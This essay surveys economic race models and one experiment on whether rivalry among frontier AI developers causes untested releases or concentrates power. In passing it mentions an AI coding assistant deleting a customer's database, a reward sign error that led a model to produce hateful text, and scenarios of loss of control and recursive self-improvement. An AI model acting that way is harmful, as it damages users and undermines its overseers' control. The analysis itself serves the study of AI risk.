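# Does competition among AI developers drive unpredictable capabilities or concentrate power?

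## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Competition in artificial intelligence is the rivalry among companies to build and sell the most capable AI systems. A frontier developer is a company that trains general AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In late 2026 the American competitors are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI, also called SpaceXAI. Mistral competes from France. In China, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba publish many of their systems as open-weight models, which means anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run the model. How many of these companies count as frontier developers depends on how close to the highest capability they must be. Companies further behind still affect competition, because a customer who can download a decent model has less reason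 to pay the leader.

The companies compete for customers, capital, staff and compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. Some have offered leading researchers pay packages worth many millions of dollars. They also have disputes over the use of each other's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying its model's abilities by distillation, which means training their own models on the answers Anthropic's model gave. Some companies also supply their rivals. Google sells computing capacity to Anthropic and a competing model to Anthropic's customers.

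Critics claim that competition among AI developers pushes them to build systems whose abilities they cannot foresee, and that it concentrates money, compute and influence in a few hands. People often make these claims together, but each needs different evidence, and researchers arrived at them through separate lines of work.

### Where the question comes from

Concern about an AI race predates the present industry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models teams that can each get ahead by skimping on safety, and finds that adding teams raises the danger in most situations. It assumes that the first AI will be extremely powerful, so concentration of power is a premise of the model rather than a finding. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019),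 written when all three were at OpenAI, applies the argument to companies that answer to customers, courts and regulators. It accepts that the race might have no end point, and a footnote adds that economists find such research races tend to produce a monopoly for the leader. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists racing, concentrated power and unforeseen abilities separately, with concentrated power under malicious use and unforeseen abilities under accidents inside organisations. It mostly leaves open whether racing causes either of the other two.

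### The two claims as hypotheses

Racing means developing faster than one would choose to if no rival could get ahead. Much of the difficulty in identifying it is that nobody can observe how fast a company would have moved without that threat. A company that hurries because its investors are impatient, or because its staff believe the product will cure diseases, is not racing. The harm in racing comes from the part of the risk that falls on other people, whom the developer does not compensate. In formal models, this is called the hazard externality, where the hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet.

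An unpredictable capability is an ability or behaviour that the developer did not foresee before training or find before use. The first hypothesis is that, given the same technical knowledge and compute, developers with close rivals put more unpredictable capabilities into use than developers without close rivals. This would work as follows. When a rival threatens to get ahead, the developer launches earlier and either tests less or takes a risk on a less familiar method, so something that patient testing would have caught reaches users.

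Any of these links can fail. Askell and colleagues concede that being first may be worth little in AI, since a later entrant can profit from the leader's research and learn what customers and regulators want. In that case, developers gain less from speed and face less pressure. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They answer that regulation, liability and buyers' caution make a drug company bear the cost of its own failures. The hypothesis is therefore about competition under weak rules, and evidence from a well-regulated industry would not refute it.

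Power concentrates when a few organisations or people hold a growing share of the market, political influence or technical advantage. The second hypothesis is that rivalry among frontier developers increases this concentration, whereas competition in textbooks spreads power out. The suggested mechanism is attrition: each round of competition costs more than the last, and companies that cannot pay drop out or sell themselves to one that can. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) adds a feedback loop in which more data makes better models, better models attract users, and users generate more data. Either cheap copying or a steady supply of investors willing to back newcomers would break the mechanism.

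Both hypotheses may be true if companies rush to release systems they only half understand and the weaker companies fail, but neither need be true if the unpredictability comes from the technology itself and new companies keep entering. It is also possible that only one is true. Many closely matched developers could release systems carelessly while power stays dispersed, whereas a developer far ahead of its rivals could take its time testing. Askell and colleagues argue that in an endless race, the leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows.

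Unpredictable capabilities can also concentrate power. If an unforeseen leap puts one company's system years ahead of the next best, that company gains an advantage it did not plan. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that governments, alarmed at what individuals might do with powerful AI, could restrict it to a trusted minority, which could help a regime entrench itself. In that case, dangerous capabilities would concentrate power even without commercial rivalry.

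Governments also race, or believe they must. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that an American race against China towards AI far beyond human ability risks defeat, war and a loss of control over the technology. Their argument only partly applies to companies, because a company that loses a race loses sales, while a state fears for its security. But a race between governments can affect competition between companies when a government that believes it is in a race removes rules that would have restrained its own companies.

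### How a developer builds a model

A developer begins with pre-training, in which it runs a vast body of text, code and images through a neural network and adjusts the parameters until the network predicts the next fragment well. This can take months on many thousands of chips. In further training, people, other models or automatic checks grade the model's attempts, and the developer reinforces whatever scored well. Staff then measure the model's ability with exam-like benchmarks and deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour. Before any customer has seen the model, employees often use it to write code and to help with research on its successor. The developer usually releases the model in steps, from selected partners to the public. Most developers keep the model on servers where they can still change it or switch it off, but a developer that publishes the weights cannot recall the copies.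 Responsible development, as Askell and colleagues define it, includes testing along the way, weighing the effects on society before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a system. Competition could lead developers to rush any of these stages, but outsiders mostly see release dates and whatever test reports the company publishes.

### What can be unpredictable

Developers can forecast a large model's average error fairly well by training a series of small models and fitting a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's average error to its size, data or compute. Particular abilities are harder to forecast, because the average error does not show whether the model will solve olympiad problems or find vulnerabilities in software. Researchers call an ability emergent when it seems absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

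Grey and Segerie recount that in 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters how well the best model would do a year later on MATH, a set of competition problems. They predicted 12.7 per cent, and the best model scored 50.3. In the next round the best score was 69.6 per cent. The forecasters had again guessed too low, but Steinhardt had not, as the score fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast. These results are old, and they are weaker evidence for the first hypothesis than they look, because the forecasters were outsiders predicting the best score in the whole field. A developer may have known much more about its own model.

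A third matter is how a system behaves in use, which is the hardest to anticipate. Askell and colleagues note that a large model has too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than human amateurs on average. Researchers nonetheless found a flaw that let amateurs beat it consistently.

Competition is a more plausible cause of capabilities that developers fail to find before use than of capabilities they fail to foresee before training. A competitor's launch could easily lead a developer to cut three weeks of testing. But it is hard to see how a launch would make a scaling law's predictions less reliable, unless it led the developer to skip small trial models or switch to an untried method.

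### Power and control

Market power is the easiest kind to measure. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squared percentage market shares of all the companies in a market. Four companies with 25 per cent each give 2,500, while one with 70 per cent and three with 10 per cent each give 5,200. Political power is the ability to shape rules and public decisions, through lobbying or because officials have come to depend on a company's systems, and no index measures it as neatly. Technological power comes from having something that others cannot match. People usually imagine a small lead becoming a large one through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times faster than a human, make decades of progress in months.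 A company can dominate sales even when three rivals have equally good models, so a high HHI is weak evidence of a technical lead.

Control is a developer's ability to keep a system within what it authorised, and to correct, withhold or stop it. This depends partly on whether the safeguards and off-switch work, and partly on whether the developer is free to use them. A company with a working off-switch may be unable to use it without losing customers to a rival. Many proposals therefore concern pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability development so that safety work can keep up. They often include a common rule, a limit on speed or conduct that binds every developer. Such a rule could restore a developer's freedom to stop without making its systems any easier to steer.

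### What each explanation predicts

Both hypotheses have to beat a third explanation, which is that technical progress would have produced the same facts without any rivalry.

| Observation | If rivalry makes capabilities less predictable | If rivalry concentrates power | If technical progress alone explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release gets shorter | Cuts follow rivals' launches and are deepest when the race is close | A leader with a safe margin tests for longer | Better tools save time, whatever rivals do |
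| Forecasts of particular abilities miss | Developers under more pressure miss by more | No clear prediction, unless one surprise creates a large lead | Hurried and patient developers miss alike |
| Users find behaviour that testers missed | Hurried releases produce more of it | Each case reaches more people, because fewer systems serve them | Cases rise with the complexity of systems and the number of users |
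| The largest companies' market shares rise | No clear prediction | Shares rise as weaker rivals run out of money | Shares rise wherever larger training runs make better models |
| The technical leader changes often | The race is close, so testing suffers | Evidence against a technical monopoly, though the same few may be trading places | Ideas spread quickly and the newest model leads |
| A developer holds back a finished model | Rare, above all just after a rival's launch | Easier for a company far ahead | Depends on what the tests found |
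| A common rule slows every developer | Fewer surprises per model | Attrition eases, unless the rule itself shuts out newcomers | As many surprises per model, arriving later |

Most single observations have at least two possible explanations. Shorter testing, for example, could result from haste or from better tools. Knowing the dates helps distinguish them. If a company cuts its test schedule in the week after a competitor's announcement, the cut is hard to attribute to better tools. Comparing developers under different competitive pressure also helps, but there are few developers and they differ in many other ways.

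Some history supports the third explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, when the space race had largely faded, and that the reactor at Chernobyl, a state project, exploded that April. Their case closest to AI is an OpenAI experiment in which researchers tidying their code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. The model, which was meant to be uplifting, learned overnight to produce hateful and sexually explicit text, and this error could have happened without any rival. Hendrycks and colleagues also give examples of harm under competition, including the Ford Pinto. Under pressure from imported cars, Ford designed the Pinto and brought it to manufacture in 25 months, with a fuel tank that could explode in rear collisions. All these cases were chosen as examples, so they show that disasters happen with and without competition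 but not how much competition adds to the risk.

Technical progress and rivalry are also not really separate causes, because rivalry helps raise the money that pays for compute. If each step in capability brings its own surprises, a race that doubles the pace of progress also doubles the surprises per year, without making any single model less predictable. Someone counting surprises per model would therefore reject the first hypothesis, while a regulator who counts them per year because its staff is fixed would accept it.

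## What rivalry does to speed and safety in formal models

In a formal model, unlike in the real industry, an economist can remove a company's rivals and work out what changes. The answer depends on what the economist assumes companies want and can do. In most models published since 2013, rivalry makes development faster or less careful. Results differ on how much each extra competitor matters and whether it is safer for competitors to know about each other's progress.

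### One choice and one winner

In the model that Armstrong and colleagues published in a journal in 2016, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ (mu) and chooses only its level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

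A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning instead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this set-up, suggests that enmity between companies might be low because being first may not be worth much and a disaster could damage the wider economy they all depend on.

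The model's Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. It is easiest to find when the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ (delta) and chooses safety s. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which limits its expected payoff to s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking therefore gives it a higher expected payoff only when s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level and cuts the risk to 40 per cent.

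The same rule explains why extra teams are dangerous. With more teams, the top two are closer in capability. The average gap between them is a third of the range of capabilities when there are two teams and a sixth when there are five. A larger μ spreads the teams out, so skill decides more of the races and risk-taking decides fewer.

### Dividing a budget between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of mental work. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises its chance of being first, while investing in safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the company down. When more companies share the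 same total resources, each puts a larger part of its share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

As the number of companies grows, the expected value of achieving AGI falls, and above a critical market size it is negative, but the companies still race. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, published an account of the paper in which Dziuda explains that a catastrophe hurts a company whether or not it joined the race.

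As a hypothetical example, suppose that winning safely is worth 10 to a company, a catastrophe is worth −30 to every company, and AGI has a 40 per cent chance of being catastrophic, whoever builds it. The winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so every company would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a company is better off trying to win, because its expected payoff from staying out is −12.

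Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, it can also lower the risk, presumably because a company that expects to profit from success has a reason to protect it. Above that size, it raises the risk.

### The price of one more month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an unreviewed working paper, Gan (2026) tries to quantify the effect of rivalry. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each of N developers has its own compute, which doubles every six months, and chooses once what share to use for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, and customers get the rest.

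A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all of them. Without one, each developer keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning, and κ (kappa) measures how much. With Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a developer that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together wins with a probability of 55 per cent instead of a third. Developers also discount future money at a rate r of 0.25 per cent a month.

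Delay gives safety research more time before each new level of capability. In Gan's numbers, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. But delay also means living longer with systems that are already dangerous, so it would only add to the risk if safety research achieved nothing. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net fall in cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period) if all the developers take one more month. A value of 5 per cent means a fall of 0.05.

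Under a common rule, all the developers arrive together and one of them gets the prize, whatever the date. The only drawback of waiting is discounting, so the industry as a whole should wait another month whenever V is at least r (0.25 per cent).

A racing developer has more to gain from speed. Arriving a month earlier reduces discounting and also raises its chance of winning by κ × (1/N) × (N − 1)/N. With three developers, this is 0.075 × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.7 percentage points. Gan converts this into a gain in expected payoff using π, the prize's share of the industry's total value, which is one half in the main case. The better odds raise expected payoff by κ(N − 1)π/N, or 2.5 per cent, and adding the discount rate brings the total gain to 2.75 per cent.

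A racing developer also saves less hazard by waiting. Gan assumes that each developer produces one Nth of the industry's hazard, so slowing down alone saves only V/N. The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

For three developers, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25 per cent plus 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3 per cent a month. Discounting contributes r, as it does under a common rule. The hazard externality adds (N − 1)r, because a developer that slows down also protects its rivals but gains nothing from protecting them. The contest for the prize adds the rest. Gan then varies the number of developers while keeping the prize at three times B, so π falls as the number rises.

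| Developers | π | Discounting (% a month) | Hazard externality | Contest | Saving needed to accept a month | Compute used for research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, common rule | – | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |
| Two, racing | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% |
| Three, racing | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Four, racing | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% |

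Two developers racing each other would take an extra month if it saved 6 per cent. If three were racing, they would not take it, even though the saving is 24 times what a common rule requires.

These figures depend on assumed inputs and are not estimates of what real developers do. The 18-month takeoff and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them scenario inputs. Gan also assumed that three racing developers would put half their compute into research, then chose κ so that the model gave that answer, so the 8.3 per cent for three developers largely reflects that assumption. The model implies that if developers race that hard and the danger is that high, discounting and the hazard externality cannot explain the racing, because together they come to only 0.75 per cent a month.

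The results depend heavily on the probability of catastrophe. If it is 25 per cent at full speed, a racing developer accepts a month of delay that saves 1.7 per cent. That is still about seven times what a common rule requires, but far below 8.3 per cent. If the probability is below about 11.8 per cent, no value of κ makes three developers choose to put half their compute into research. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Gan replies that a model that assumes a full-speed takeoff should use a higher figure than a forecast that does not. This is reasonable, but it means that the results are relevant mainly to people who already think the danger is large.

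The contest's share of the added risk is also less certain than the paper's abstract first suggests. Removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule if the hazard externality remains, but only 39 per cent if the externality is removed first. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the hazard responds three times as strongly to any private gain from speed as one that counts all of it. Gan reports both figures and their average, 65 per cent, which falls to 44 per cent when the probability of catastrophe is 25 per cent.

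The safest row of the table is also the least realistic. Under the common rule, developers almost stop capability research and take 69 months to get through the takeoff, while their compute grows nearly 3,000-fold. It is hard to see who would pay for those chips. The model leaves out this question because it fixes the growth rate of compute and excludes customer revenue from the developers' payoffs. If the rule may delay arrival by at most a year, the lowest chance of catastrophe the developers can achieve is 47 per cent.

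### Who bears the risk and who gets the benefit

Gan's hazard externality covers only the risk to other developers. The model's common rule serves the developers' joint interest and does not account for losses to the public. A rule that also protected the public would presumably be stricter.

But a developer does not keep all the benefits of its work either. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, first consider a monopolist deciding when to deploy a possibly unsafe system. They find that its timing is best for society when two ratios are equal. The first is the harm that falls on others divided by the harm the company pays for. The second is the customers' gain, after subtracting the price, divided by the company's profit. If customers gain three times as much as the company earns, the company has the right incentive when it pays for a quarter of the harm. If it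 had to pay for more, it would be too cautious. Courts could perhaps get near that balance for ordinary accidents, but if a catastrophe destroys the company, there may be nobody left to pay its share.

### When companies can respond to each other

In all three race models, each developer chooses once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research or of institutions, rises at a constant speed g, strictly between 0 and 1, that the companies cannot affect. A disaster can happen only when the more capable of the two systems is above the threshold. The risk can grow with the distance above it, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

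Each extra unit of capability raises a company's own profit at a proportional rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β, so both companies earn more when both advance.

A company that keeps level with the threshold advances at speed g, so racing gives it 1 − g more capability per unit of time. If both companies race instead of pacing, each company's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If a company races against a rival that will race regardless, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α, because the rival's progress reduces them by the same amount whether or not the company races. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two gains with what they call the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give a race starting from the threshold the same value it has in the model.

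When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is worthwhile even if both companies do it. Racing is then an equilibrium, and permanent pacing from a level start is not. When the hazard is above (1 − g)α, a company does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never slows down. Pacing is then an equilibrium, and unconditional racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do.

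One of the paper's examples falls in this middle region. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the effective hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Both companies would be better off pacing, but a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit, against 0.3448 from racing at once. This difference of only about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the race going. If both companies expect restraint, however, the threat of a permanent race after any breach can keep them pacing.

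Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If g rises to 0.9 in the same example, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard is enough to keep both companies at the threshold. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1. Restraint is also harder to start once the companies are far beyond the threshold, because safety would take so long to catch up, with the danger continuing in the meantime, that they would rather keep racing.

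Some other models conflict with the finding that great danger produces restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies the theory of investment under uncertainty, describes a "suicide region" in which competitive pressure makes companies invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to lose value. Making the shared catastrophe larger does not stop them. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies also race for a prize with negative value.

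The models seem to disagree largely because they differ on whether a company can make itself safer by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends only on the leading system. A leader that has reached the threshold can avoid the danger by advancing no faster than the threshold does, at least until its rival overtakes it. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that drops out is still exposed to everyone else's AGI. The suicide region also depends on a different kind of prize, a decisive strategic advantage, which a company would be very reluctant to leave to a rival. Restraint out of self-interest is therefore most plausible when one developer is clearly ahead and expects to be in business for a long time, and much less plausible when five developers are level and believe that the winner takes everything.

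### Does another developer make the others faster?

Gan's table suggests that each new developer makes the others race harder. This result depends on the main version's assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given speed is the same however many developers there are. A newcomer therefore reduces every other developer's share of the hazard, which gives them less reason to slow down.

Gan also tries the opposite assumption, that every developer brings its own fixed amount of hazard, equal to a third of what three developers produce together. A developer that slows down then saves the same amount of hazard however many rivals it has. The contest also weakens beyond a certain number of developers, because the prize is a smaller part of the industry's value and each developer is less likely to win it. With the same inputs, the saving a developer needs to accept a month of delay is about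 7.5 per cent with two developers, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five. A fourth or fifth developer therefore makes each of the others slightly more willing to wait.

Each additional developer is another source of hazard, and in Gan's calculations for one to five developers, total risk rises with each one. Gan presents this as a numerical result that might not hold for other inputs.

The second assumption seems closer to the case people usually have in mind, in which a newcomer buys its own chips and trains its own models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead describe an industry in which the same resources are split among more companies. That would fit a shortage of chips or researchers, where a newcomer can grow only by taking them from others. All three versions imply that more developers mean more danger, but only two imply that each developer becomes more reckless, which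 someone would need to show in order to blame an individual company's conduct on the number of its rivals.

The models also treat developers as equals, which matters when applying them to a count of real companies. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with full information, the leader responds only to the team just behind it, so adding a sixth developer two years behind the rest would not change the result.

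### Should rivals know how far the others have got?

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Suppose, for example, that two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, and that neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose full safety, each has an even chance of winning. If one team then cuts its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises to about 55 per cent, but its AI is safe only 90 per cent of the time, so its expected payoff falls slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. Larger cuts reduce the payoff further. Both teams therefore take every precaution, and there are no disasters.

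When both teams can see both capabilities, a leader that is ahead by 1 or more still takes every precaution. If the gap is smaller, the leader cuts its safety level to match the gap, and the average risk of disaster is about 42 per cent. The teams were safer without this information because neither could tell when a small sacrifice of safety would be decisive.

Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about hidden capabilities. In one version of their model, a company's progress stays hidden, and doesn't affect profits or risk, until the company deploys a system after a fixed lag. It can therefore stop pacing and race unseen during the lag. If safety advances at half of full speed, a six-month lag lets the company build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond.

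When danger is low, pacing fails with or without a lag. When the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive a lag of any length, because a company has reason to keep to the threshold whatever it sees. When the hazard is between the cutoffs and never rises above the upper one, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough.

The two results are compatible because the developers use the information differently in each model. In the earlier model, teams learn who is ahead before making their only decision, and use this to judge how much safety they can give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep learning what their rivals are doing and can retaliate. Developers that release several models a year are closer to the second situation. They would move towards the first if one of them neared an irreversible lead, since there would be no later round in which to punish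 it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly finds that verifying research slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable.

The type of information shared also matters. A developer could reveal how much compute it is using for its next training run, which would help rivals detect a breach of an agreement to slow down, without revealing how good its unreleased model is and therefore how close the race is. The formal models cannot separate these two kinds of information because they treat capability as a single number.

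### Safety that customers pay for

In the race models, a developer gives something up to be safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety directly lowers a team's score. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, it uses resources that could have gone to speed, and in Gan's, a chip used for safety research cannot also be used for capability research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies cannot invest in safety, but they have to slow down to let it catch up.

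One objection is that customers want safe products. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, one reader argued that teams would have to be safe in some respects for their systems to be effective in the real world. For example, a coding assistant that deletes a customer's database is both unsafe and a bad product, and a developer that fixes the problem may gain customers from a rival that does not. In that case safety helps a team compete, and the model should add it to the team's score instead of subtracting it.

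*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, concedes that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, and that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. It makes an exception for unlikely catastrophes, arguing that companies neglect the research needed to foresee them.

This exception follows from which failures customers can see and which ones harm them. A customer notices unreliable code within days and suffers from it. If a model helps a stranger make a biological weapon, the harm falls mostly on people who never bought anything. Customers also can't compare developers' records on preventing a loss of control that has never happened, so a company that spent twice as much on prevention would have little to show them.

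The assumption that safety work slows development is therefore wrong as a general claim, but more defensible for work to prevent the catastrophes that these formal models are about. That work is not sharply separate from other safety work, though. Training an AI system to do what its user asked makes it more useful and may also make it easier to control. Improving a product therefore probably provides some protection against catastrophe, but nobody has measured how much.

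In Gan's model, racing developers offset part of the benefit of safer methods by moving faster. Suppose that safety research became a quarter more productive without extra effort, perhaps because commercial work on reliability had useful side effects. If developers kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But they respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent. With larger improvements, the added speed also offsets between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk.

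### What the models leave out

None of the four race models lets a developer choose how predictable its systems are. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose the chance of disaster directly and know exactly what effect each level of safety will have. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, spending on safety lowers the risk of doom. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the distance above the threshold determines the hazard. Gan's model comes closest, with a "step hazard" that represents the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. This hazard is fixed for each level of capability, though a developer can reduce it by accumulating safety research before taking the step. The developer cannot choose a better-understood design, run more small trial models, or test for longer before release.

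Choi and colleagues do include testing in their main model, in which two companies each choose whether to deploy a system in the first period or wait until the second. Either system may be unsafe. A company that deploys early gains a larger share of the market and learns from experience whether its system is safe, while a company that waits runs a beta test, which gives an imperfect signal. An early deployer can withdraw an unsafe system, but the system may already have done harm by then. In effect, the companies choose whether to check for safety before or after the public is exposed, which is close to the hypothesis that rivals release systems they have not properly tested.

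Rivalry does not always lead to a race. When early deployment brings a large advantage, both companies may release too soon. This is more likely when their systems share the same underlying technology, because if one system turns out to be safe, the other is more likely to be safe too, and a company that waited would then face a rival already established in the market. Sometimes each company rushes only because it expects the other to.

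But if the systems are similar and beta tests are poor, each company can learn about its own system by watching what happens to its rival's. Both may then wait, even when deploying both systems would serve their joint interest. If the advantage from moving first stays the same, a higher chance that a system is unsafe shifts the outcome from deploying too early to deploying too little. When that chance is high enough, neither company deploys in the first period, whether they compete or coordinate.

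The likelihood that a system is unsafe and the accuracy of the test are still inputs in this model. A company can respond to competition only by skipping the wait, not by running a worse test. The model therefore covers a hurried launch but not a decision to build a system that is harder to understand.

All of these models also assume that the companies know the odds and agree about them. Because the models give every company the same discount rate and the same hazard, they can't represent the disagreement among real developers about the danger. The developer that worries least has the least reason to wait, and it may set the pace for everyone else.

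The number of companies is also an assumption. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies, as do Choi and colleagues, and the other authors vary the number. Choi and colleagues let the companies decide when to enter the market, but a company that enters late gets a smaller share without going out of business. No developer in any of these models runs out of money or buys a rival, and no investor backs a newcomer. The models can therefore show how an industry with few developers might behave, but not whether rivalry would reduce six developers to two.

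## Whether developers behave as the models say

The formal models show what developers would do if they weighed speed against danger as economists assume. Two researchers have tested how people choose by putting volunteers into a simplified race. There is also a record, most of it from 2026, of companies weakening promises and stopping training runs.

### A race for two pounds

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They paired the participants and told each one to act for a company in a technological race. The final analysis covers 338 participants.

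In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had moved further won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Players also earned up to 2.4 points each round, and Unsafe earned more than Safe whatever the rival chose.

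Unsafe choices carried a private risk. At the end, the winner (or each player, after a tie) could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, if they had chosen it in every round.

The rules reward choosing Unsafe occasionally, even when choosing it every time does much worse than always choosing Safe. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and the maximum risk is 90 per cent. Two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins by half a step with a setback risk of only 10 per cent, and can expect about 99 points. A player who chooses Unsafe every time against a rival who always chooses Safe can expect about 12.

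Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by their choice among coin-flip gambles, to affect how often people chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time.

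The researchers added the 10 per cent group after participants had behaved differently from what the original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, which was significantly different from the other two groups in a simple comparison of averages. But 69 per cent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent group. The difference is no longer significant in a regression that controls for nationality and allows for paired participants influencing each other.

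### Copying a rival and falling behind

The paper's main findings come from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers designed after their registered hypotheses had failed. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For example, a player in a level race who has just chosen Safe might have a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe next if the rival also chose Safe. In the paper's main regressions, that chance rises to about 65 per cent if the rival chose Unsafe.

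In the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, it rises only to about 57 per cent, and the increase narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. This type of regression allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, so part of the apparent copying may reflect lasting differences between pairs, although copying in the first few rounds could itself create such differences.

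The evidence that falling behind makes players choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a one-step lead would lower a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43 per cent. The statistical significance of this effect depends on whether the regression includes the player's first move. After choosing Unsafe, however, players who are further ahead are estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

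The game's rules could also produce this pattern even if players did not fear falling behind. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose risks nothing by choosing Unsafe and earns more in each round. But a company's customers and the courts would hold it responsible for an accident even if it trailed its rivals.

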